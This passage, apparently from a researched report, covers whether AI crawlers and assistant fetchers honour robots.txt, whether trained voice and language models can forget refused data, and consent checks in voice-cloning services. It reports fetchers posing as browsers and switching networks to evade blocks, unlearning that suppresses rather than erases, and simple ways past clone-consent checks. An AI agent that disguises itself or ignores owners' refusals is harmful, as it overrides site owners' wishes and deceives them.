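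Disguised bots distort the figures in the other direction, because a bot that poses as an ordinary browser is not counted among self-declared bots, however many bans it ignores. The 130 bots in the Duke study had all identified themselves by name, so they are a better-behaved group than bots in general.

#### What a server log leaves out

Even a perfect log records only a crawler's visits to a site. Other researchers found that language models had memorised text from sites whose robots.txt restricted access. This can happen even if no crawler disobeyed, because the company may have collected the text before the restriction or taken it from a copy on another site.

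OpenAI also states that if a site allows both its search crawler and its training crawler, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes. A site that blocks only the training crawler relies on OpenAI to keep pages its search crawler collects out of its training data. Outsiders can't check this from the site's server logs.

### Fetchers that act for a user

Cloudflare saw fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grow more than 15-fold over 2025. The assistants' developers disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these fetches. OpenAI used to say that ChatGPT-User, its fetcher, followed the file, but removed that commitment from its documentation on 9 December 2025. It now says the rules "may not apply" because a user starts the visit. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity says its own fetcher generally ignores the file for the same reason. Google took this position in March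 2026, when it added an agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file: the training crawler, the search crawler and Claude-User, which fetches pages for users.

#### Who reads the file

Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how these fetchers behave by putting pages on two of their own websites and asking AI services about those pages. Each page's address contained a tag unique to one service, so the researchers could tell which service had sent a request even when the program hid its name. Each page also held a secret code, so an assistant that quoted it had evidently read the page.

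Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9 percent of its page visits. It kept each copy for 60 to 70 minutes, so a new ban could take about an hour to reach it. ChatGPT-User never requested the file. As far as the researchers could tell, xAI's fetcher didn't either.

Both test sites allowed all crawlers, so the experiment shows which crawlers read robots.txt, not which would obey a ban. Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. Their data do not fully support this, since a company could consult a copy of the file that another of its crawlers had collected, but the conclusion matches OpenAI's own account of its policy.

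The researchers also tried ten consumer apps by hand. One requested the file before fetching its first page and five did not. Two results were unclear, including Claude's, because Claude-User had already visited the site in earlier tests. The other two fetched no pages.

xAI's fetcher was the hardest to refuse. It presented itself as a browser on a Mac and sent a median of six requests for each question, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's sent one. Its 8,286 requests came from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks. In a random sample of 100, the researchers traced 62 to internet and phone companies, the kind of network that ordinary readers use. A site owner can bar ChatGPT-User by name even if OpenAI ignores the rule, but the owner has no name to write down for this fetcher.

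#### Who fetches a forbidden page

TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers, found that about 15 percent of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached pages those sites had forbidden. This figure comes from PPC Land (2026), which relies on Search Engine Journal's account of TollBit's report. The violations were concentrated in a few bots. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had barred them by name.

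TollBit also sells content licensing, so it gains when publishers conclude that robots.txt doesn't work. It counts every request for a forbidden page as a bypass, whether or not the operator has promised to obey robots.txt. This is a reasonable way to measure whether companies defer to a stated wish, since a publisher has still refused even though OpenAI has announced that it may disregard the refusal. It would be a poor way to measure broken promises, because the count includes operators that never promised to comply.

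The figures are also hard to compare between companies, because a bot can only violate a rule if a site has set one. In Europe, 9 percent of sites bar Claude-User, compared with 26 percent in North America. For Perplexity's fetcher, the shares are 13 and 26 percent. More sites bar ChatGPT-User than any other fetcher, so it had more chances to be recorded violating a rule.

Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a more direct test. The trade site gave each of twelve assistants two secret addresses on one website, one open and one forbidden by robots.txt, and asked for a summary of each page and the reference number on it. Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Mistral, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE and Kimi fetched the forbidden page, while ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not.

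Several of the nine were hard to recognise. Microsoft's Copilot relied on Diffbot, a scraping company, to visit the page with a program that looked like an ordinary browser. Kimi identified itself as running on a version of Windows that does not exist. Mistral's fetcher identified itself correctly but still read the page.

| Assistant | Company's stated policy for user requests | Requested robots.txt (Chen and colleagues) | Left the forbidden page alone (Search Engine World) |
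|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The rules may not apply | No | Yes |
| Claude | Obeys | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity | Generally ignores the file | Not tested through its API | Yes |
| Gemini | Generally ignores the file | No usable result | No |
| Grok | None stated | No | No |

ChatGPT's row looks contradictory, but Search Engine World ran only one round on one site, and an assistant that ignores bans half the time would pass that test half the time. Search Engine World also used the chat app, whereas Chen and colleagues reached OpenAI's fetcher through the interface for programmers. TollBit's data cover far more sites and agree with OpenAI's documentation, so a site owner should not count on ChatGPT staying away. Perplexity's pass is equally weak evidence, because the company says its fetcher generally ignores the file.

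Asking the assistant doesn't settle the matter either. Perplexity told Search Engine World that it could not open a page the server had just delivered to it.

#### Pages that arrive by another route

A company can obey a page's ban on its own bots and still show users that page. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with 20 invented websites that gave each visiting crawler different facts. One crawler might read that a woman named Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot then said New York, the text had reached it through the first crawler.

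Of the 18 chatbots that returned any of this material, ten repeated facts that the sites had given only to the crawlers of Google, Microsoft's Bing or Brave, a smaller search engine. Claude's facts came through Brave, which it was already publicly known to use. Perplexity's use of text served to Google's crawler had not been public knowledge. Anthropic's promise to obey robots.txt covers only its own three bots, so a site that blocks all three can still appear in Claude's answers through a search engine the site allows.

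After two months the researchers took ten of the sites offline and barred all bots from the other ten. Over the following two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups. The bots had collected the pages while they were allowed to, so this does not prove that anyone broke a rule. Duck.ai, the assistant of the search engine DuckDuckGo, stopped using both groups of sites, so it is possible to act on a late refusal. But few owners would bar search engines to keep their pages away from chatbots, because they would lose the readers those engines send.

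### Is a user's request different from a crawl?

Those who would exempt user requests from robots.txt argue that a browser also opens whatever page its user asks for, without checking the file. If a listener pastes the address of Ilse Brandt's website into Corvid's assistant and asks what is on the page, he could have opened it himself, and he may need the help if he is blind or can't read German. Chen and colleagues note that the robots.txt standard defines rules for crawlers and does not cover fetches that a user triggers.

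The comparison gets weaker when the user doesn't choose the page. If the listener asks for a good narrator of crime novels, Corvid's system decides which sites to open, and he may never learn that it visited Brandt's. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which one question led to 10 to 40 fetches. Search Engine World and Chen and colleagues both gave the assistants exact addresses, so their tests cover the case where the exemption is easiest to defend. TollBit's logs would include both kinds of visit.

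Companies also store the pages they fetch. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral apps answered a second account's question from a page they had fetched for the first, without visiting the site again. A browser's stored copy serves the person who opened the page, but a copy shared among users works more like a small search index, and robots.txt was written to govern indexes. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for about 30 minutes at OpenAI and for a day or more at Anthropic and xAI.

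When a site owner bars all bots, a company could fairly read the rule as not covering visits made at a user's request, because the owner may have been thinking only of crawlers. But a rule that bars ChatGPT-User by name can only mean that the owner refuses the visits OpenAI exempts, so applying the exemption there amounts to putting the user's wish above the owner's.

Putting the user's wish above the site's can be the right choice. A hotel that blocks assistants from reading its bad reviews has a weak claim against a traveller who wants a summary of them. But the company making the choice profits from answering, and the site may get nothing. In a Pew Research Center study of Google, people clicked a source cited in an AI summary in only 1 percent of visits. Anthropic's commitment shows that a company can run a popular assistant without this exemption, although search engines' copies of pages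 make the commitment easier to keep.

OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, determines whether a site appears in ChatGPT's search answers, and OpenAI says it respects a ban on that crawler. Search Engine Journal points out that a site that bans both bots drops out of those answers and may still have its pages fetched.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of deliberately evading refusals. Customers had complained that Perplexity kept reading their sites after they had barred its bots in robots.txt and blocked them in the firewall. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and barred all bots from them. When it asked Perplexity about their contents, Perplexity answered in detail.

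Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, another crawler visited the site posing as Chrome on a Mac. According to Cloudflare, this crawler used addresses outside Perplexity's published list, changed networks to get around blocks, and made three to six million requests a day. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read robots.txt and stopped. Four months later, OpenAI dropped its commitment to obey robots.txt.

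A Perplexity spokesman dismissed the accusation as a sales pitch. In a longer reply, the company said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a firm that rents out automated browsers, for Perplexity's. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not the kind of bot robots.txt is meant for.

Perplexity's reply is a serious answer to the figure of millions, which Cloudflare had inferred from traffic patterns across its network, but it does much less to explain the test domains. Nobody else had reason to visit those domains, and Perplexity's answers contained their content. Even if a BrowserBase browser fetched the pages, Perplexity still obtained text from sites that had refused it. Its argument about users is closer to a defence of this practice than a denial.

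Cloudflare had its own interest, since it sells protection against bots. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the hidden traffic, but it complained publicly rather than going to court. Chowdhury, writing in September 2026, still treats the matter as an open dispute and concludes only that robots.txt depends on visitors identifying themselves truthfully.

### From requests to blocks

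Disputes like this one have pushed site owners towards controls that a visitor cannot simply ignore. A company such as Cloudflare sits between a website and its visitors, so it can block a request before it reaches the site. In *Obituary*, a mock death notice for robots.txt, Fries dates its death to Cloudflare's decision in July 2025 to block AI crawlers by default, and blames AI companies' disregard for the file.

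Cloudflare went further in 2026. It now sorts AI bots by behaviour into Search, Agent and Training groups. Search bots index pages to answer questions later, while Agent bots, including ChatGPT-User, act on a person's behalf in real time. Since 15 September, Cloudflare has by default blocked Training and Agent bots, but not Search bots, on pages that carry advertisements on newly joined domains. Owners can change the settings. More than 20 percent of the web uses Cloudflare, so the default will reach a large share of new sites.

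Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows that the owner wants a person to see the page, so its default does nothing for a site without advertisements. If Brandt put her voice samples on a new website without advertisements, Corvid's training crawler could still fetch them unless she changed the setting or the crawler obeyed her robots.txt. The default protects publishers' income, but people also refuse for other reasons.

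Refusing can also do site owners more harm than it used to. Some companies use one crawler for several purposes, and Cloudflare now applies the strictest rule for any of those purposes to the whole crawler. PPC Land reports that owners who block Training therefore also block Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's Applebot, unless they opt out of the change. A small publisher that gets most of its readers from Google could lose much of its audience. Cloudflare wants operators to split their crawlers by purpose, which would let owners refuse training without disappearing from search. Until Google does so, Cloudflare's pressure on Google harms owners who refuse training.

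#### What a block can stop

Blocking works best against bots that identify themselves. It adds little against Claude-User, which checks the written rules anyway, but it helps a great deal against ChatGPT-User and Mistral's fetcher, which identify themselves but may fetch forbidden pages. It is much weaker against xAI's fetcher, which appears to use the addresses of internet and phone companies, because blocking all of those addresses would also block human readers.

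Engineers are trying to make a crawler's identity harder to fake. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, a crawler's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key the operator has posted online. Someone else's crawler that only put "GPTBot" in the name field would fail the check. On 1 September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force adopted the scheme as a standards-track document.

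Signatures would remove most of the impostors that distort compliance statistics. They would not expose an unsigned scraper that passes for a person, since nobody can force it to sign. Chowdhury instead proposes rewarding signed visitors with access to paid pages and to whatever their users have subscribed to.

Cloudflare removes verified status from bots that abuse site owners' stated limits on reuse, and it blocks unverified bots by default across its network. The company calls this "a deterrent with teeth". The threat gives AI companies a commercial reason to follow the limits, so their compliance on sites that use Cloudflare is weaker evidence of respect for owners' wishes than compliance on a small server with only a text file.

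## Can a refusal be honoured after a model has been trained?

Cloudflare's blocks protect only pages that a crawler has not yet copied, and many people find out long after the copying that their material was used. Suppose Ilse Brandt learns that Corvid's assistant offers a voice like hers, and that Corvid trained it on 5 million hours of audio, of which 40 hours, or 0.0008 percent, came from her audiobooks. She writes to Corvid and refuses permission.

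From cheapest to most expensive, Corvid can withdraw the voice, block attempts to copy Brandt, leave her recordings out of the next model, try to make the present model forget her, retrain it without her recordings, or delete it. The more expensive options do not always do more for Brandt, because removing her recordings does not necessarily remove the resemblance.

### Withdrawing the voice and blocking copies

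When a company withdraws a product voice, as OpenAI did with Sky, it removes the voice from the menu. A company can do this in a day, but it doesn't change the model, the recordings or the clips that customers have already made. Outsiders can check the menu, but they can't see whether Corvid still supplies the voice to business customers or has kept the settings that would restore it.

A block also stops customers from recreating the voice. Corvid could reject prompts that contain Brandt's name, or compare finished audio with a sample of her speech. OpenAI uses a block when people ask it to delete their personal information. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the company said that "untraining" a language model is not currently feasible. Instead, OpenAI puts the person's details on a blocklist that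 keeps them out of ChatGPT's answers, and filters them out of later training runs. It does this only when it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking, so it may not do it for someone with a common name. The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to delete their information.

Lee and colleagues built a system that blocks voice cloning inside the model while it generates speech. At each stage, the model represents a voice sample as long lists of numbers. The system averages the lists of 30 other speakers and subtracts that average from the refused speaker's list. The difference gives a direction, which is roughly how her voice differs from other people's. The system then takes the part of her list that lies along this direction, multiplies it by 1.2 and subtracts it. If her list were (3, 4) and the direction (0, 1), that part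 would be 4, so the system would subtract 4.8 from the second number and leave (3, −0.8). The first number, which might carry the words or the rhythm, would not change.

The method needs one recording of the person and no further training. It cut the average similarity score from 0.657 to 0.477 for speakers in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for new speakers. A good deal of resemblance remains, compared with the score of 0.106 that a rival method achieved on speakers in the training data by substituting random voices.

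The researchers call this unlearning, but it leaves the model unchanged, and anyone who runs the model without the extra step gets the full imitation. If Corvid had released its model for download, it could block Brandt's voice only on its own servers. It would also have to keep a sample of her voice to recognise it, even though she wants the company to have none. Outsiders can show that a block fails by getting past it once, but they can't prove that it works, however many of their attempts fail.

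### Leaving the recordings out of the next model

To leave Brandt out of its next model, Corvid first has to find her material in its training data. Her publisher's files probably carry her name, but a fan's upload may not, and matching software may miss altered copies. Meanwhile, the current model stays in service until Corvid retires it, and it may influence its successor, because developers can train new models partly on the output of old ones. Wilf-Townsend (2025) notes in the law review article *The Deletion Remedy* that a company that loses its data but keeps its models can still use them to help with future training.

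In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, reached a settlement with Amazon. The FTC had accused the company of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices to train speech recognition, and of deceiving parents about deletion. The order barred Amazon from building or improving models with recordings that were due for deletion, but let it keep the models it had already trained on them.

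#### Copies that a late refusal does not reach

If Brandt adds a line to her robots.txt today, she is asking crawlers not to fetch her pages from now on. The request doesn't cover copies a company made in 2023. The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had no retention schedule for text scraped from public websites and stored it "as long as necessary to train successive iterations" of its models. Under such a policy, a page copied once can go into every later model unless someone filters it out. OpenAI has since agreed to confirm to the regulators that it protects its retired datasets from use in active development, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*.

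Copies of the data also pass to other people. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a public set of about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, most of whom had never been asked. Researchers had already downloaded it and kept using copies and datasets derived from it. European law requires an organisation that erases someone's data to tell everyone it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This rule helps when the recipient is a known business partner, but does little about strangers who downloaded a public file.

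Private transfers can be harder still to trace. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly 3 million users' photos to Clarifai, which makes facial-recognition software. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the companies had no formal agreement and set no limits on use, and that users got no notice and no chance to opt out. An OkCupid user who closed his account in 2015 would not have known to ask Clarifai to delete his photo.

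Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai told the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted OKCupid users' photos. The company told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them and had not shared the data. It did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long they had been in use.

### Making a trained model forget

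Machine unlearning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, to weaken the effect of particular data. The crudest method runs training in reverse on that data, which often damages everything else the model has learned.

Kim and colleagues trained a voice-cloning model on 50,000 hours of audiobooks, then compared several methods of stopping it from imitating ten narrators. They picked the narrators at random, with about 20 minutes of recordings each.

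| Method | Similarity to the ten narrators (lower is better) | Similarity when copying other speakers (higher is better) | Words wrong in the ten narrators' voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1 percent |
| Training a new model without their recordings | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2 percent |
| Running training backwards on their recordings | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0 percent |
| Pushing the model away from its old output | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2 percent |
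| Teaching the model to answer in a random voice | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4 percent |

The fourth method got almost half the words wrong, as the last column shows, although it looks successful in the other columns. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to produce noise instead of another person's voice.

Their own method, in the bottom row, starts by having the original model read a text with no voice sample, which produces a different voice each time. They then trained the model to respond in such a voice whenever it was given a clip of one of the ten narrators. The resulting score of 0.169 is about the same as for recordings of two different people. Human listeners had rated the original model's imitations of the ten narrators 4.44 for similarity, higher than real recordings of the same people (3.89). After the training, the rating for imitations fell to 1.28. The method also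 worked for a speaker who was not in the training data, lowering the score from 0.678 to 0.186.

This result did not carry over well to another model. Lee and colleagues ran the method's published code on a different voice cloner. Similarity to the refused speakers fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, the model got worse at copying everyone else, and the process took 430 hours on two graphics processors. Lee's team was promoting a rival method, so it had little incentive to get the best results from this one. Still, a company's success with one model does not show that the method will work on its next.

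#### Who else gets forgotten

Kim and colleagues warn that protecting one person's voice could restrict the use of similar voices. If Corvid made its model forget Brandt, the assistant might no longer copy the voice of a narrator who sounded like her, even for that narrator's own audiobooks.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) explains that removing one celebrity from an image model can easily affect the others, because their faces share much of their representation inside the model. When an earlier method removed Bruce Lee, the model's pictures of Tom Cruise scored 13.11 on a measure of how far a set of images has drifted, where lower is better. The paper's new method reduced that score to 5.89. *EMMA* (2025) tested five removal methods on celebrities, art styles and other subjects, and found that models often failed to draw things that merely looked like what the researchers had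 removed. Some methods also made the models' gender and ethnic biases worse.

#### What comes back

*EMMA* also found that an erased subject could reappear when the prompt referred to it only indirectly. Tests of unlearning usually ask for the person by name, so they may miss this.

*TEA* (2026) describes a more careful test, in which the researchers removed up to ten celebrities from an image model at once. Each round used 250 pictures of the removed people and 2,500 of people the model should still be able to draw. The researchers also checked whether the pictures contained a face at all, because a model that drew no faces would pass a test of whether the removed people could still be recognised. They note that these checks do not show whether someone with full access to the model could recover the removed people, so they also attacked the models to test this.

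Language models show the same weakness. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that current methods mostly suppress knowledge rather than erase it. The knowledge can return under deliberate probing, or after someone trains the model a little more on harmless material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the second effect to the syntax of the new training text. Customers often train a model further for their own purposes, so they could bring back forgotten material unintentionally. If voice models behave the same way, a Corvid customer who tuned the assistant for a call centre might revive Brandt's voice without having heard of her.

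OpenAI has an interest in saying that untraining is not feasible, since it would otherwise have to do it, but this research largely supports the claim if the goal is a guarantee. Outsiders can run an ordinary listening test on a public product, but a serious test needs the model's weights. Companies rarely share those, so it would probably take a regulator or a court to get such a test done.

### Retraining without the recordings

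Training a new model from scratch on everything except Brandt's recordings removes their influence completely, provided that Corvid finds every copy. The obstacle is cost. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Speech models are usually much cheaper to train. If Corvid's model cost $2 million, retraining it for Brandt alone would cost $50,000 for each hour of her recordings. If Corvid handled 500 refusals in one retraining, the cost would be $4,000 a person.

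Researchers have proposed splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. With 20 equal parts, Corvid would have to retrain only the model whose part included Brandt, for about 5 percent of the full cost. But each model trains on only a twentieth of the data, and the big generative models depend on as much data as possible.

A new model trained without Brandt's recordings would still imitate Brandt's voice almost as well. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, leaving the ten narrators out of a new model's training data made its imitations of them only slightly less similar. The model had learned how voices vary from the other recordings, so it needed only a short clip of a narrator to imitate that voice. Musicians similarly allege that Suno's newest model still imitates artists by name, although the company says it built the model from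 scratch on licensed music.

Retraining a model without the disputed material is much more effective for text. A language model that has never seen Brandt's unpublished memoir cannot recite it. Retraining therefore helps people who object to a company using their work, but does little for those who object to being imitated. Brandt objects to both, and would also need the company to block imitations.

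A retrained model can still copy her voice, so nobody could tell by listening whether Corvid had retrained it. An auditor would need the list of training files and the records of the training run.

### Deleting the model

Deleting the model removes whatever it learned from Brandt, along with whatever it learned from the other 4,999,960 hours. Deletion does not affect copies customers have downloaded or models others have built from the model. It also does not stop Corvid from training a replacement that can imitate her from a clip.

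#### The FTC's orders

The FTC first required a company to delete algorithms in 2019, when it acted against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The better precedent for photographs and voices is its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The agency alleged that Everalbum had trained facial recognition on users' pictures while misleading them about their control over the feature. According to the FTC, the app turned on face recognition automatically for everyone outside three American states and the European Union, and gave them no way to turn it off. The company also allegedly kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them.

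Everalbum had to delete those photos, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' pictures. The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that the company had 90 days to destroy the models. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, it had to report on its compliance a year later, and the FTC agreed to publish the report after an advocacy group asked it to. A public report lets outsiders read about the company's compliance, but the company writes it, and no one can check it by inspecting a deleted model.

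Similar orders followed. The FTC required Ring, which makes home cameras, to delete models derived from customers' videos unless this was technically infeasible. Its 2024 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as criminals, also required the company to tell third parties to delete what they had received, a step most orders do not require.

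These orders typically cover any model developed "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and thinks it could be grossly disproportionate. Applied to Corvid, it would destroy a model built from 5 million hours of audio because of 40 of those hours. He thinks courts should weigh how much the company knew and how culpable it was, who would be hurt by the deletion, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. Under that approach, an earlier refusal from Brandt would count heavily in favour of deletion, because it would show that Corvid went ahead knowing her wishes. A company that collected her files without knowing about her would have a good argument for blocking her voice and paying her instead of deleting the model.

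A weakness of the proportionality argument is that almost nobody's data is a large share of a big model's training data. If each person's 0.0008 percent is too little to justify deletion, a company that wronged a hundred thousand people separately could keep the whole model. Wilf-Townsend accepts that model deletion deters misconduct in a way fines often don't, and a court that ruled it out would need another penalty large enough to be as strong a deterrent.

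The FTC has become less keen on ordering deletion. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with OkCupid that required no deletion and no payment, although Reuters notes that the agency had no power to fine the company for these violations. The same day, commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but added that all options remained available. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports both the settlement and his remarks. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, deleted its models after the agency's scrutiny, although the settlement did not require it to.

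#### Regulators and courts elsewhere

The law firm Fox Rothschild (2024) summarises an opinion from the EU's board of data protection authorities, under which a regulator may order a company to erase part of a dataset, all of it, or the model itself, as the FTC did with Everalbum. Erasing the model has to be proportionate, and the regulator should consider whether the company could retrain it instead.

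The Canadian investigation had a milder outcome. The regulators found that OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on personal information without valid consent. DWW reports that OpenAI has retired those models, limited the personal information it uses to train new ones, and promised quarterly reports. Retiring a model takes it out of service but does not delete its weights, and by then OpenAI had newer models to sell.

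Several plaintiffs in American copyright cases have asked for models to be destroyed. *The New York Times*, for example, wants a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that incorporate its articles, relying on a section of the Copyright Act that lets judges have items used to make infringing copies destroyed. When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on whether it could order a model's deletion. In its settlement with authors, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated books it had downloaded, but not its models. The plaintiffs were in a poor position to demand the models' destruction because the judge had already held that the training was fair use, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) recounts.

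A Munich court came closer in November 2025, in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and held that storing them in the weights was unlawful copying in itself. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics, which a filter on ChatGPT's answers would not achieve. The company could still appeal. A week earlier, Getty had lost a similar argument about Stability AI's model in London. On the Munich court's reasoning, Brandt would have a much better chance of forcing Corvid to change its model if the assistant could reproduce a passage from one of her recordings than if it only sounded like her.

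## When do AI companies ask first?

A company that gets permission before it builds anything has nothing to delete or untrain later. Asking first is normal in some parts of the industry. Film studios need an actor's consent before they use a digital replica, some voice-cloning services make the speaker record a statement, and Suno has promised a group of musicians control over their own voices. Most of these arrangements followed a strike or a lawsuit, but a few companies asked, or held a product back, before anyone is known to have complained.

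### Consent checks in voice cloning

A voice-cloning service that receives a clip from a customer has to decide whether the speaker agreed to be cloned. The cheapest method is to accept the customer's word, given by ticking a box.

A read-aloud statement is harder to fake. Suppose a stranger wants to clone Ilse Brandt from her audiobooks. The service displays a sentence in which the speaker gives her name and agrees to the copying, and asks for a recording of it. Speech recognition checks the words, and voice matching compares the recording with the uploaded clips, using the same kind of similarity score as David Greene's forensic test. The stranger would fail the voice check if he read the sentence himself, and the word check if he submitted a clip from her audiobooks. Microsoft uses both checks in its custom voice service for businesses, which opened in 2021.

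A list of blocked voices works without the customer's cooperation, but it protects only the people on it. The service stores a numerical description of each protected voice and rejects uploads that are too similar to one. ElevenLabs, a leading voice-cloning company, said in 2024 that it was building such a list for candidates in American and British elections.

#### The Consumer Reports test

In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published an assessment of six voice-cloning products. Its testers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each product, using existing audio. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) and NBC News' *AI can steal your voice* describe the results.

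| Product | What it asked for | How a stranger could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration | Tick the box |
| Resemble AI | A recording made live | Play an old recording aloud from a computer |
| Descript | A spoken consent statement | Have a clone from another service read it |

In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, Consumer Reports asks companies to add a technical way of confirming the speaker's consent. It warns that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. Four of the six companies' products were free, and the other two cost $5 and $1.

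The testers cloned one colleague's voice, so they learned what the products allow but not how often strangers abuse them. Still, the last row of the table is discouraging for careful companies, because as long as one service accepts a ticked box, a customer can make a clone there and use it to read another service's consent statement. Changing the consent statement each time would stop customers from using old recordings, but a clone can read any statement, so a strict service would also have to detect synthetic speech.

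Asking customers to tick a box to confirm consent keeps sign-up quick and leaves them to blame for misuse, and the law has put little pressure on general-purpose cloning tools. Technical difficulty does not explain the practice, since ElevenLabs already made customers pass a read-aloud check for its more accurate professional clones, but not for its instant ones. Consumer Reports found that Lovo still relied on the customer's word ten months after Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage had sued it over their voices.

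Descript was asking for spoken consent before Consumer Reports tested it, and its stated principles are a reasonable explanation. But Descript sells software for editing podcasts and videos, and most of its customers presumably want to copy their own voices, so the check costs it few sales. The same check would be stronger evidence of principle at a company whose customers want to copy other people's voices.

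#### Speechify, sixteen months later

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, worked with law students from UCLA to re-examine Speechify, one of the six. The federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general, describes a script that Speechify asks the speaker to read before the customer ticks the box. Consumer Reports had found only the box in 2025, so the script looks like an improvement.

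The group alleges that the safeguard is ineffective. Its testers found that the software did not check whether speakers read the on-screen script, and that customers could skip the script by uploading a file. They cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure without permission. They also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat a fake 2024 robocall that told voters to skip the New Hampshire primary.

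These are an advocacy group's allegations about a single product, and no regulator has ruled on them. If they are true, the script may be worse than having no script for someone like Brandt, because it gives the impression that Speechify has verified consent that nobody gave.

### Licensed celebrity voices

Speechify does license some voices, including those of the rapper Snoop Dogg and the actress Gwyneth Paltrow, according to the same complaint. In November 2025, ElevenLabs opened a marketplace where businesses can request the voices of stars such as Michael Caine from the rights holders. Neither company is known to have asked because these stars complained, but both had little choice. Almost any right of publicity law requires a company to get a star's permission before selling a voice under the star's name, and the name is a large part of what the company is selling.

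Both companies were among the four that, in 2025, accepted a customer's word that everyone else had consented. A company can therefore negotiate with Paltrow's representatives for her voice and accept a ticked box as confirmation that a narrator has agreed to the use of theirs.

Even when a company licenses a voice, it can be unclear which uses the person agreed to. The complaint alleges that Speechify's customers can make its celebrity voices say almost anything. A celebrity who agrees to have her voice read people's articles aloud has not obviously agreed to have it read a scammer's script, and her agent would need to raise that issue before she signs.

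### What the actors' union won

When the actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in July 2023, its chief negotiator said that studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans forever. The studios disputed this. The strike lasted 118 days, and the contract that ended it contained the union's first broad rules on digital replicas in film and television.

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, sets out the rules for digital replicas of performers. A producer must give a performer 48 hours' notice before scanning her, or notify her when it hires her if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The request for consent must be conspicuous and include a reasonably specific description of the intended use. The producer owns the replica but must ask her again before using it in another project or in a different way.

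The producer also pays for the days the performer would have worked, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. If she earns $2,000 a day and her replica's scenes would have taken her three days, the replica costs the producer $6,000, plus residuals, the payments performers receive when a production is shown again. This removes much of the financial reason to use a replica instead of the person.

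#### The 2026 round

The union and the studios reached their next agreement on 2 May 2026 without a strike. Members ratified it on 4 June with 91.42 percent in favour, although only about 19 percent of those eligible voted, according to Dalton's Associated Press report, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). The agreement runs until June 2030. *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which the Association of Talent Agents wrote for its members, lists the main changes on replicas.

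| Question | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover a replica built from ordinary footage, without a scan? | Unclear | Yes |
| Can a producer use a replica to dub a performer into another language without asking? | Yes | No, if filming starts in July 2027 or later |
| Can a producer use a replica during a strike? | Yes, if the performer had already consented to that use | No, if the use needs consent and she could refuse to work |
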